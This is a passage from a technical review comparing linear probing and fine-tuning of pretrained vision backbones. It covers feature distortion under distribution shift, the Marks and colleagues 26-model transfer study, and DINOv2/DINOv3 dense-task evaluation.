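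The effect appears even with two inputs and one feature. Suppose the true function is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂, which is correct up to scale. The only training point is (1, 0), with y = 1.

Linear probing solves 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414. At the unseen point (0, 1), the model correctly predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1.

Fine-tuning changes the feature's weights b₁ and b₂ as well as v. The training point has x₂ = 0, so b₂ stays at 0.707. The gradient of b₁ is proportional to v and that of v is proportional to b₁, with the same factor in both, so b₁² − v² never changes if the steps are very small. With a head that starts at zero, this quantity is 0.707² = 0.5 throughout. Training stops when the model fits the point, which means b₁v = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ gives

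$$b_1^2 - \frac{1}{b_1^2} = 0.5$$

whose positive solution is b₁ = 1.13, so v = 0.88. The model fits (1, 0) perfectly, but at (0, 1) it predicts 0.88 × 0.707 = 0.62 instead of 1. Fine-tuning has stretched the feature along x₁, and the stretched feature needs a smaller head than the unstretched x₂ direction does.

Stopping early would not help. As v rises steadily from 0 to 0.88, the prediction at (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.62, so the model does best on x₂ at the end of training.

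### The lower bound and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this, a lower bound on the error on shifted data that holds throughout fine-tuning. The bound grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal head, and with how strongly the features respond to directions absent from the training data. It shrinks as the number of features grows and as the pretrained features get worse.

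The bound holds because a model fine-tuned from a random head ends up wrong in either the covered or the uncovered directions. Features in the uncovered directions stay as they were, so predicting well there requires a nearly ideal head. A random head must change a lot to become one. But the head and the features change together, as b₁ and v did, so a large change in the head also greatly changes the features of the training images, and the ideal head no longer suits them.

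The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The pretrained features are close to a set of ideal features that suits both the training data and the shifted data. The bound subtracts the features' error, so for poor features it can fall below zero and say nothing. It doesn't prove that fine-tuning wins in that case, though the MoCo v1 result points that way.
- The training images leave many directions uncovered, and the shifted images vary in those directions. If the shifted images lay wholly within the span of the training images, a model that fitted the training images exactly would also be right on them.
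- No combination of the features lies entirely within the covered directions. In the example, a feature that depended only on x₁ would simply be rescaled by fine-tuning, and both methods would give the same predictions.
- The head starts at zero or at random, and the head and the backbone learn at the same rate with very small steps. A large learning rate is therefore not needed for distortion to occur.

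The comparison with linear probing also assumes that the labels are an exact linear function of the ideal features. Under this assumption, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. On data from the training distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can correct them and a linear head can't.

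The theorem shows that distortion can happen even with good features and careful training. But real networks are not linear, and real shifts are seldom at right angles to the training data, so experiments are needed to determine how much of the gap in the table distortion explains.

### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

Because a poor starting head causes the damage, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head with the backbone frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, linear probing ends with v = 1.414 and fits the training point exactly. The error, vᵀBx − y, is then zero. The gradients for v and B both contain this factor, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the prediction at (0, 1) remains 1.

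When the features are imperfect, the probed head leaves some error, so fine-tuning still changes the backbone. Kumar and colleagues' proof that linear probing followed by fine-tuning avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough. The evidence for using the combination in practice is experimental. It averaged 85.7% accuracy on images like those used in training and 68.9% on shifted ones, outperforming either method alone on both. On STL it reached 90.7%, against 82.4% for fine-tuning, and the two were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 itself.

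It scored lower than plain fine-tuning on North American satellite images (51.8% against 56.5%). On Living-17 with the CLIP backbones, it still scored about 1.5 points below linear probing under shift (77.0% against 78.6% for the ResNet-50, and 86.1% against 87.6% for the ViT-B).

Other ways of protecting the features also helped on Living-17 with MoCo v2. In this comparison, plain fine-tuning scored 77.7% under shift. A learning rate ten times higher for the head gave 80.4%, and a penalty on moving the backbone's weights away from their pretrained values gave 80.0%. Freezing the backbone and training a second network beside it gave 81.0%, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning gave 82.6%. All of these methods limit how far the pretrained features can move, so their gains give some support to the idea that protecting the features helps under shift.

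### Checks on the explanation

If fine-tuning's drop in accuracy came only from overfitting the training images, stopping training at the right moment could avoid it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing the learning rate and stopping point on the shifted test data, which a real user could not do. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and to 67.1% for linear probing, whose regularization penalty was chosen the same way. The order reversed only on FMoW, where fine-tuning led by 40.2% to 37.1%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the fine-tuned score.

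They also measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning, using the Euclidean distance between the features before and after. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted images. When fine-tuning started from a probed head, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Features of images from the training distribution also moved more on the other datasets, except on FMoW, where those of shifted images moved more under plain fine-tuning (0.056 against 0.049).

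Fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images less than those of other images, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small. In the two-layer model, features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. On Living-17, Entity-30 and DomainNet, the features of shifted images moved 77% to 89% as far as the others. Most of the change from fine-tuning evidently reaches shifted images too, so these distances are only modest evidence that uneven change causes the loss of accuracy.

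### Disagreement over CLIP

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, repeated the distance measurement on CLIP ViTs of three sizes and didn't find the predicted pattern. On ImageNet, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images about as much as those of unshifted images, and on DomainNet it moved them more. Nam and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the theory's assumptions, especially that shifted data are orthogonal to the training data.

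They also compared starting heads. CLIP can classify images without further training because its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector that can serve as the head's weights for that class. The table gives results for a ViT-B/16. Each shifted score is an average over four test sets. The DomainNet models were trained on photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted | DomainNet photos | DomainNet, shifted |
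|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text head, no training | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Linear probing | 78.6 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 83.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 53.0 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 82.1 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning from the text head | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |

Fine-tuning from a zero-initialized head beats linear probing under distribution shift on both datasets and at all three model sizes. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning changes the features less, as Kumar and colleagues predicted, but performs worst.

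Here the probed head does much worse on shifted images than the untrained text head, so probing is a poor measure of performance on them. The two-layer theory assumes that probing finds a nearly ideal head. When it doesn't, fine-tuning from the probed head starts with that head's errors. The text head's success still fits the theory's claim that the starting head matters.

Kumar and colleagues used the same type of model on ImageNet and found the opposite order, with linear probing averaging 58.1% over the four shifted sets and fine-tuning 48.1%. Differences in training may explain much of this. Nam and colleagues' fine-tuned model is better on ImageNet (83.1% against 81.7%) as well as under shift, which suggests that Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning run was not close to the best available. Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and found that higher rates and longer training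 raised accuracy on images like those in the training set but lowered it on shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues searched from 0.0001 up for plain fine-tuning but from 0.00001 up for fine-tuning after linear probing, so on ImageNet the two-stage method also had lower rates available. They reported that the comparison was not very sensitive to the learning rate, but they tested only three rates spanning a factor of ten.

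Linear probing did keep an advantage on ImageNet-Adversarial, where Nam and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scored 44.3% with a probe and 37.8% after fine-tuning from zero.

Nam and colleagues proposed a different cause, that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image and text encoders. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the match between images and random strings of text, and found that methods that changed it less kept more of their accuracy under shift. This evidence is a correlation, and the proposed cause can't explain losses in MoCo, which has no text encoder.

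### Larger comparisons of fine-tuning and frozen backbones

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel et al. (2022) trained over 31,000 networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. With the full training sets, fine-tuning the whole network was better than training only the head on most tasks. Even with ten images per class, training only the head was better on just 40% of tasks.

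In these experiments, higher accuracy on the training distribution never went systematically with lower accuracy under shift. The two were often weakly related, and their rank correlation averaged only about 0.49. These results do not strictly contradict Kumar and colleagues, who expected fine-tuning to do better when ImageNet features are a poor match for the task. They suggest, however, that the conditions under which linear probing does better are uncommon among ordinary transfer tasks.

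*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) departs further from the original finding. It compares seven ways of adapting a model across six training domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest score under shift, 61% (± 5), and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73% (± 2). The other six strategies scored about the same, so it is hard to credit any one of them with protecting the features.

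The opposing evidence comes mostly from settings with specialised or scarce data. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and each client then adapts the model to its own data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that linear probing followed by fine-tuning consistently beats full fine-tuning in this setting. Clients' models lost more accuracy on the shared task where their features had changed more. The paper also extends the two-layer analysis to cases where clients differ in how inputs map to labels as well as in the inputs themselves.

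*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapts DINOv3 to finding manipulated regions in images. With plentiful training data from several sources, full fine-tuning trails LoRA by only 2.1 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With scarce data, full fine-tuning collapses on test images from other datasets, while LoRA still performs well. The paper's explanation, that LoRA preserves DINOv3's general features, is plausible. But LoRA also trains far fewer weights, so overfitting in full fine-tuning would produce the same pattern.

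*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares its own method, which trains on frozen features, with fine-tuning the same model for medical images. The frozen-feature method did better on every dataset. It also beat a version that kept the encoder frozen and fine-tuned only the decoder, so freezing does not fully explain its advantage.

### Later theory

The two-layer linear model cannot learn a feature that pretraining missed. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied that case with a non-linear network. The labels depend on several features, and pretraining has found all but one. Linear probing can't learn the missing feature, and full fine-tuning learns it but distorts the others.

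Boursier and Flammarion's analysis is less favourable to linear probing followed by fine-tuning. While one feature is missing, the probe compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. When fine-tuning learns the missing feature, the head has to readjust, and the old features change along with it. In a simulation with 20 known features and 4,000 training examples, the method did well early on, then deteriorated, and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. They concluded that it only delays the distortion.

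They analysed a remedy in which the head learns much faster than the backbone. In the two-dimensional example, if v learns r times as fast as b₁, then r·b₁² − v² stays fixed at 0.5r. The prediction at (0, 1) is 0.87 at r = 10 and 0.98 at r = 100, close to the correct value of 1, because the head does most of the fitting before the feature has moved far. In their limiting case, the network learns the new feature and leaves the old ones intact, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many features it already has. Learning all the features from scratch would need more examples as that number grows. Training is slow, however. Their test data also came from the same distribution as the training data, so the simulation tests generalisation from few examples, not performance under shift.

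Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied another simplified linear network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They found that the sizes of the initial weights before pretraining determine whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features, refines them or largely ignores them. Fine-tuning can both reuse and refine the features when the initial weights are smaller in the early layers than in the later ones. Initial weight sizes also affected generalisation in ResNets trained on small image datasets. If this holds for large models, two backbones with equally good features could respond differently to the same fine-tuning, much as Lee and colleagues found when they varied weight decay in pretraining.

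*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) treats distortion as one factor among several. Its theorem for models such as CLIP has three terms: how far the weights move from their pretrained values, how sharply the loss rises around the solution, and how differently the features treat training and shifted images. By this account, staying near the pretrained weights protects accuracy on shifted images but leaves the model vulnerable to adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool it.

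### Using the scores to judge generalisation

A high frozen score on a shifted test set can mean that the backbone extrapolates to new kinds of image, or that its pretraining already included them. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes the latter, since the ideal features have to suit both distributions. They chose their models on the same reasoning. CLIP had seen many sketches and drawings, and MoCo v2 was pretrained without labels on ImageNet, the source of the Living-17 and Entity-30 images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) objects more generally to testing CLIP on standard shifted sets, because CLIP's pretraining data may contain the supposedly unseen kinds of image. Such a score is still useful to someone whose future images resemble the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence of performance on kinds of image missing from that data.

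Models with similar accuracy on ImageNet can differ much more on shifted test sets. A linear probe on *DINOv3*'s largest model scores 88.4% on ImageNet, 1.1 points above DINOv2's. The gap is 10 points on renditions (91.1% against 81.1%), 5.9 on sketches and 12.6 on ObjectNet. Each probe was trained only on ImageNet, with the backbone frozen. DINOv3 had a much larger backbone and more pretraining data, so the gains can't be credited to a better objective. The comparison doesn't include fine-tuned models.

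Another kind of shift, between the pretraining data and the task's data, may explain why a probe on a middle layer sometimes beats one on the last. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probes every layer of a ViT before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the frozen model's middle layers hold up better than its last ones as the task moves away from the pretraining data. But it ranks the tasks by the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned models, which makes the argument partly circular. Odonnat and colleagues ordered datasets by fine-tuned accuracy instead, from 99.2% on flowers to 89.6% on images with speckle noise, and saw the same pattern, though that order could also reflect how hard the tasks are.

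Most experiments in this section compare two ways of using one backbone. For a researcher choosing between backbones, the protocol that gives higher accuracy need not give the more reliable ranking. On Living-17, linear probing ranks four backbones in the order CLIP ViT-B, MoCo v2, CLIP ResNet-50, MoCo v1, both with and without the shift. Fine-tuning places MoCo v1 above the CLIP ResNet-50 in both cases. Accuracy without the shift therefore predicted the full ranking under shift only when the protocol stayed the same. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and this comparison does not cover accuracy on new datasets with their own labels, but it favours testing a backbone in the way its eventual user will train it.

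## Which score best predicts transfer across many models

Several studies have ranked more models than the four tested on Living-17, and on many more datasets. The earliest evidence was mostly unfavorable to linear probing. The most systematic study, by Marks and colleagues, compared 26 models and found that linear probing on ImageNet predicts transfer best on average, although a different score works better for people who plan to fine-tune.

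### Benchmarks from 2019 and 2020

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, defined a good pretrained model as one that learns varied new tasks from few labels. An algorithm A receives n labelled examples of a task T, written D, and produces a classifier. Its score is

$$\mathrm{Score}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P_T}\ \mathcal{E}_T\big[A(D_T^n)\big]$$

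where 𝓔 is accuracy on the task's test images and P is the distribution of tasks that a person could solve by sight alone. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so the benchmark, VTAB, averages over 19 fixed tasks, usually with n = 1,000. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs and four use satellite or medical images. The other eight ask about the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest car is.

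Zhai and colleagues compared 18 models with ResNet-50 or similar backbones, all but one pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each model on every task, then repeated the test with a linear classifier on frozen features.

One reversal involved a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. As a frozen backbone, the discriminator scored 43.3% on average, beating a jigsaw model, which learns to put shuffled patches in order, and a patch-location model, which learns to predict where one patch lies relative to another. After fine-tuning, both of those models clearly beat the discriminator.

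Models trained with 10% of the ImageNet labels and a self-supervised task on all the images also trailed a fully supervised model by more under a linear probe (4 to 5 points) than after fine-tuning (1 to 2 points). Model rankings from the two measures often agreed poorly within a single task, especially on satellite, medical and scene-structure tasks.

Zhai and colleagues concluded that linear evaluation is a poor proxy for how few labels a model needs. Their conclusion is persuasive for users who can fine-tune, because even with 1,000 labels the supervised model scored 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear probe. The GAN result is weaker evidence about self-supervised learning because the discriminator was trained with ImageNet's class labels. The study also predates MoCo, MAE and most of the other models compared so far.

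Fine-tuned scores in VTAB also depend on the size of the hyperparameter search. The main study tried four settings per task. A much larger search raised the supervised model's score from 65.6% to 71.2% and the score of a network trained from random weights from 42.1% to 59.2%, which roughly halved the apparent benefit of pretraining.

Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019), in *Probing the State of the Art*, tested whether linear classification accuracy on still images predicts performance on temporal activity localisation, the task of marking when each action in a long video begins and ends. They kept the backbones frozen in both tests but trained a much larger, non-linear network for the video task. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and average recall on two video datasets. Recall is the share of true actions that the network finds when it may propose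 100 or 1,000 time spans.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10, linear | Thumos14, 100 proposals | Thumos14, 1,000 proposals | Gymnastics, 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 90.5 | 22.8 | 47.1 | 31.1 |
| AMDIM, self-supervised on images | 87.7 | 18.6 | 44.4 | 31.7 |
| TimeCycle, self-supervised on video | 67.2 | 16.7 | 49.5 | 31.9 |
| CorrFlow, self-supervised on video | 59.7 | 11.3 | 47.9 | 36.3 |

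On Gymnastics, the order is the reverse of that on CIFAR-10, though three of the four scores are within a point of each other. On Thumos14 with 100 proposals, the order is the same as on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 proposals, the models trained on video score highest. Resnick and colleagues concluded that a linear probe is an insufficient test of progress. Their data support this, but whether the rankings disagree can depend on which video score is used.

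They also found that an untrained TimeCycle network scored 81.3% on CIFAR-10, 14 points more than the trained one. They inferred that TimeCycle's training objective makes images harder to separate linearly. They kept the backbones frozen, so the experiment did not test fine-tuning.

*How Useful Is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) compared linear probing and fine-tuning while varying the number of labels. According to Marks and colleagues, its authors, Alejandro Newell and Jia Deng, found that linear performance did not correlate with fine-tuned performance, and that a method that succeeded in one setting might not succeed in another.

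Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) found that accuracy on ImageNet correlated highly with accuracy on new classification datasets that had many labels. The correlation was weaker for classification with few labels, and weaker still for object detection and dense tasks. No self-supervised method was best overall.

Linear and fine-tuned scores can also rise together. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), Ting Chen and colleagues pretrained ResNets of several depths and widths, all with SimCLR v2, and larger networks tended to do better under both protocols. This is compatible with the other studies, because a better network tends to improve every score when models differ mainly in size, whereas VTAB compared models with very different training objectives. The MoCo variants in the detection tests showed the same pattern.

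### The design of the 26-model study

Marks and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They collected 26 published checkpoints, 17 with a ResNet-50 backbone and nine with a ViT-B. The ResNets range from early jigsaw and rotation-prediction models to DINO and MoCo v3. The ViTs are DINO, MoCo v3, iBOT, MAE, BEiTv2 and four other masked models (MaskFeat, MILAN, EVA and PixMIM).

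They scored every checkpoint on ImageNet in five ways: k-NN evaluation, linear probing, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then ran k-NN evaluation, linear probing and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets:

- Pascal VOC and Caltech-256, which show mostly everyday objects
- CUB, the bird dataset
- three versions of iNaturalist, with labels for family, genus or species and 1,103 classes in each version
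- five sets from ImageNet-D, which shows ImageNet's classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches

Marks and colleagues chose one typical recipe per protocol from the literature and applied it to every model. Linear probing and full fine-tuning each ran for 100 epochs, and fine-tuning on few labels ran for 30. They normalised the features before linear probing and k-NN evaluation but not before fine-tuning.

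They ran most experiments once. To estimate the noise, they ran one model three times for each combination of protocol and dataset that they checked. The standard deviation was below 0.7 points in every case except fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, where it was 2.6. For full fine-tuning on ImageNet it was 0.1.

### What predicted the transfer rankings

After normalisation, linear probing and k-NN evaluation ranked the 26 models almost identically on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning correlated least with the other ImageNet scores, at 0.79 on average.

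Linear probing on ImageNet was also the best predictor of rankings on the eleven transfer datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85, followed by k-NN evaluation at 0.84. These averages combine three transfer scores, two of which come from frozen backbones, so the result partly reflects one frozen-backbone score predicting another. On datasets with new categories, the ImageNet k-NN ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the transfer k-NN ranking, compared with 0.62 for the ImageNet fine-tuning ranking.

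Someone who plans to fine-tune a model cares only about its fine-tuned transfer accuracy. Accuracy after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet predicted this with a correlation of 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. Linear probing, k-NN evaluation and fine-tuning on few labels all predicted it better in both cases, and fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted it best.

Models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy after full fine-tuning can transfer very differently. ResNet-50s pretrained with SimSiam and Barlow Twins, both joint-embedding methods, score 74.3% and 74.2% on ImageNet after full fine-tuning, but 26.4% and 61.2% when fine-tuned on CUB. Linear probing on ImageNet also gives similar scores, 69.2% for SimSiam and 70.8% for Barlow Twins. Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels shows a larger gap, with SimSiam at 53.7% and Barlow Twins at 66.2%.

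Marks and colleagues offered two explanations for the success of the 10% score. The first is that the transfer datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes fewer steps. With the study's batch sizes, fine-tuning takes about 500,000 steps on all of ImageNet, 15,000 on a tenth of it and 19,000 on CUB. A model that adapts slowly therefore has time to catch up on the full ImageNet but not on the two smaller datasets. The second is that the study's probes normalise the features and its fine-tuning does not, which puts the probes at a disadvantage as predictors of fine-tuned scores.

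The 10% score also takes much less compute than full fine-tuning or linear probing. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, they estimated 184 GPU hours for full fine-tuning, 70 for linear probing, 6.5 for fine-tuning on 10% of the labels and 1.3 for k-NN evaluation. The 70 hours include running the backbone in every epoch.

### Each backbone separately

The 26 models use two architectures, which affects how well each score predicts transfer. The table shows the rank correlation between each of three ImageNet scores and the models' fine-tuned accuracy averaged over the eleven datasets, first for all the models and then for each architecture alone. These correlations are calculated from the published accuracies and are not directly comparable with those in the paper, because the paper handles the datasets in groups.

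| ImageNet score | All 26 models | 17 ResNet-50s | 9 ViT-Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, normalised | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning on 10% of the labels predicts transfer well in every column. Full fine-tuning is a worse predictor than linear probing only when ResNets and ViTs are pooled. Within each architecture, it predicts fine-tuned transfer better than linear probing does.

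Fine-tuning on ImageNet places eight of the nine ViTs above every ResNet, but not all of them keep that position on smaller datasets. The MoCo v3 ViT falls from 6th in ImageNet fine-tuning to 13th in average transfer accuracy, PixMIM from 8th to 19th, and MaskFeat from 10th to last. Linear probing on ImageNet had already placed PixMIM and MaskFeat below most of the ResNets. The study gives little reason to distrust full fine-tuning as a predictor when choosing between ViTs, though with nine models a few swaps in rank would change the correlation coefficient considerably.

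The fine-tuned transfer scores also have a weakness, because the fine-tuning recipe seems to have suited some models badly. On CUB, the MoCo v3 ViT scores 71.8% with a normalised linear probe but 59.0% after fine-tuning. On Pascal VOC, nine of the 26 models score lower after fine-tuning than with the probe.

Marks and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation before the classifier made a large difference to MaskFeat when it had few training steps, but little to the DINO ResNet-50. Their transfer ranking therefore partly measures how well each backbone tolerates a standard recipe without normalisation, much as Lee and colleagues' tests with borrowed recipes did.

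The standard recipe also changes the ImageNet ranking. The table below compares Marks and colleagues' scores for five ViTs with the published fine-tuned scores given earlier.

| Model | Linear, standard recipe | Fine-tuned, standard recipe | Fine-tuned, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 78.9 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| BEiTv2 | 78.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINO | 77.6 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
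| MAE | 66.7 | 79.3 | 83.6 |

The rank correlation between linear and fine-tuned accuracy is 0.9 with the standard recipe and 0.5 with the published scores. MAE ranks fifth with the standard recipe and third with the published scores, and DINO does the opposite. The published scores may favour teams that searched harder for a good recipe, and the standard recipe favours models that suit it. Much of the disagreement between linear probing and fine-tuning that the MAE paper reported disappears when every model gets the same recipe, but MAE also loses much of its accuracy.

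### Does the backbone explain the gap?

Kaiming He and colleagues attributed MAE's large gain from fine-tuning to strong but non-linear features. Marks and colleagues proposed that the architecture explains the gain better. They plotted fine-tuned accuracy against linear accuracy on ImageNet for all 26 models and fitted a line through the points. A model above the line does better after fine-tuning than the line predicts from its linear accuracy.

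All nine ViTs lie above the line. DINO and MoCo v3 are available with both backbones, and each moves from below the line to above it when a ViT replaces the ResNet. Marks and colleagues concluded that the relatively high fine-tuned accuracy comes from the backbone, not the type of pretraining method.

Architecture affects fine-tuned accuracy in these data. MAE's ViT-B and SimCLR's ResNet-50 have similar linear accuracy, 66.7% and 68.1%, but MAE reaches 79.3% after fine-tuning and SimCLR 74.6%. A likely reason is that a ViT-B can learn more from ImageNet's labels than a ResNet-50 can. He and colleagues' ViT-B reached 82.3% from random weights, while the supervised ResNet-50 in the MoCo comparison reached 76.5%. The ViTs' higher fine-tuned accuracy therefore need not reflect anything about their pretrained features.

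The size of the gap between the two scores is a separate matter, and here the backbone explains little.

| Model | Backbone | Linear | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 2.7 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 3.7 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B | 76.3 | 80.8 | 4.5 |
| MAE | ViT-B | 66.7 | 79.3 | 12.6 |

Changing from a ResNet to a ViT widens the gap by 1.0 point for DINO and 1.7 points for MoCo v3. Changing from MoCo v3 to MAE widens it by 8.1 points, which architecture can't explain because both models use the same ViT. Park and colleagues' experiment with mixed losses supports the same conclusion.

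The sample can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining method. Seven of the nine ViTs learned by predicting hidden patches (the exceptions are DINO and MoCo v3), but none of the 17 ResNets did, so the study can't show what masking does to a convolutional network. A line fitted through all 26 points will therefore mix the two effects.

The gap also varies widely among the seven masked models, from 3.6 points for iBOT, which adds a DINO-style loss, to 24.7 for MaskFeat, which predicts simple descriptions of edges in the hidden patches. BEiTv2 and MILAN have gaps of 6.6 and 5.6 points, close to MoCo v3's. A division into two families is too coarse to predict how much a model gains from fine-tuning.

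A wide gap also doesn't show that a model has strong non-linear features. The ResNet-50 trained on jigsaw puzzles has the widest gap, scoring 32.5% under a linear probe and 72.2% after fine-tuning. Its features are poor, and fine-tuning on more than a million labelled images makes up for most of that. MaskFeat has the widest gap among the ViTs and the lowest average accuracy of all 26 models after fine-tuning on the transfer datasets. The study has no baseline trained from random weights to show how much pretraining added to each fine-tuned score.

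### How far the result extends

Marks and colleagues tested only classification, because adding detection, segmentation and depth estimation would have required much more compute. Ericsson and colleagues' result suggests that the correlations would be lower on those tasks. Marks and colleagues also tested only one size of each architecture. MAE's linear-probing accuracy gets closer to MoCo v3's as the models grow, so the ranking could be different for larger models.

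All 26 models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, although MILAN and EVA also used features from models trained with language. The study therefore can't show whether an ImageNet probe predicts transfer equally well for a model such as DINOv2, which learned from a much larger collection and for which ImageNet is more like another transfer dataset. The study's division of datasets into "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" is also crude, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, since Caltech-256 and microscope images would both count as out-of-domain for an ImageNet model.

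*Battle of the Backbones* is broader than the study by Marks and colleagues. It reports over 1,500 training runs on tasks that include classification, detection and evaluation on shifted data, and its models include image-and-text models and the backbone of an image generator. It is meant to help users choose a backbone, while Marks and colleagues asked which score a developer should trust.

*Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* offers a partial check on how well linear-probe and fine-tuning scores agree. Every backbone was more accurate on average after full fine-tuning than under a linear probe. The gain was largest for a ResNet-50 with random weights and only 0.91 points for the largest DINOv2 model. A linear probe therefore makes DINOv2 look better relative to backbones that gain more from fine-tuning, and could rank it too high for a hospital that plans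 to fine-tune.

*Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* reports a clearer disagreement between the two protocols. Compared with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, CLIP and DINO pretraining improved linear probing and k-NN evaluation on medical images but did not necessarily improve end-to-end training. DINO's frozen features came close to the end-to-end baseline, so the frozen scores were useful for users who would keep the backbone fixed, but they did not reliably predict which model would be best after full training. Both benchmarks measure frozen and fine-tuned accuracy on the medical images themselves, so they test whether the two protocols agree on a new dataset, but not whether an ImageNet score would have predicted either ranking.

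## Image classification against segmentation and depth in DINOv3

ImageNet accuracy can be a much worse guide to performance on segmentation and depth estimation than on new classification datasets, even between two checkpoints of one model. During DINOv3's training, linear accuracy on ImageNet kept rising after segmentation with the same backbone had started to get worse.

### Dense tasks on a frozen backbone

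A dense linear probe applies the same linear layer to each patch token separately. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used this method to test DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 is a family of ViTs trained on 142 million images with DINO's loss on the class token and iBOT's loss on masked patches.

For segmentation, the layer gives each patch a score for every class. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 512 by 512 pixels yields a 32 by 32 grid of scores, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the image. The metric is mean IoU (mIoU), which measures overlap as IoU does for detection boxes, but over the pixels of each class, and then averages over the classes.

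For depth, Oquab and colleagues attached the class token to each patch token and divided the range of possible distances into 256 bins. A linear layer scores the bins, and the scores determine the predicted distance. The usual measure is the root mean squared error over n pixels,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat d_i - d_i)^2}$$

where d is the true distance and d̂ the predicted one, so lower is better. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes and KITTI contains road scenes.

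Correspondence tests need no trained head. For a patch in one image, the researcher picks the patch in another image whose features have the highest cosine similarity. On SPair-71k, the two images show different objects of the same class, so a patch on one cat's ear should match the same ear on another cat. A match counts if it lands within a tenth of the image's longer side from the true point. On NAVI, the images show one object from two viewpoints, and the match must fall within 5 cm of the true point in three dimensions. Video tracking on DAVIS works similarly. The researcher outlines the objects in the first frame and passes the labels on to similar patches in later frames.

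### DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning

Oquab and colleagues worried that they had accidentally specialised their models for linear probes, so they also fine-tuned the largest one, a ViT-g with 1.1 billion parameters, on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5% with images 224 pixels wide, and from 86.7% to 88.9% at 448 pixels. They called fine-tuning "optional" because the features were strong with or without it.

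That is a fair description for ImageNet, where MAE's ViT-L gained about 10 points from fine-tuning. But DINOv2's 2-point gain still removes about 15% of the frozen model's errors, and a better recipe might gain more, because DINOv2 used an existing one without tuning it. ImageNet's training images were also part of DINOv2's pretraining data, so the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning would add on unfamiliar images.

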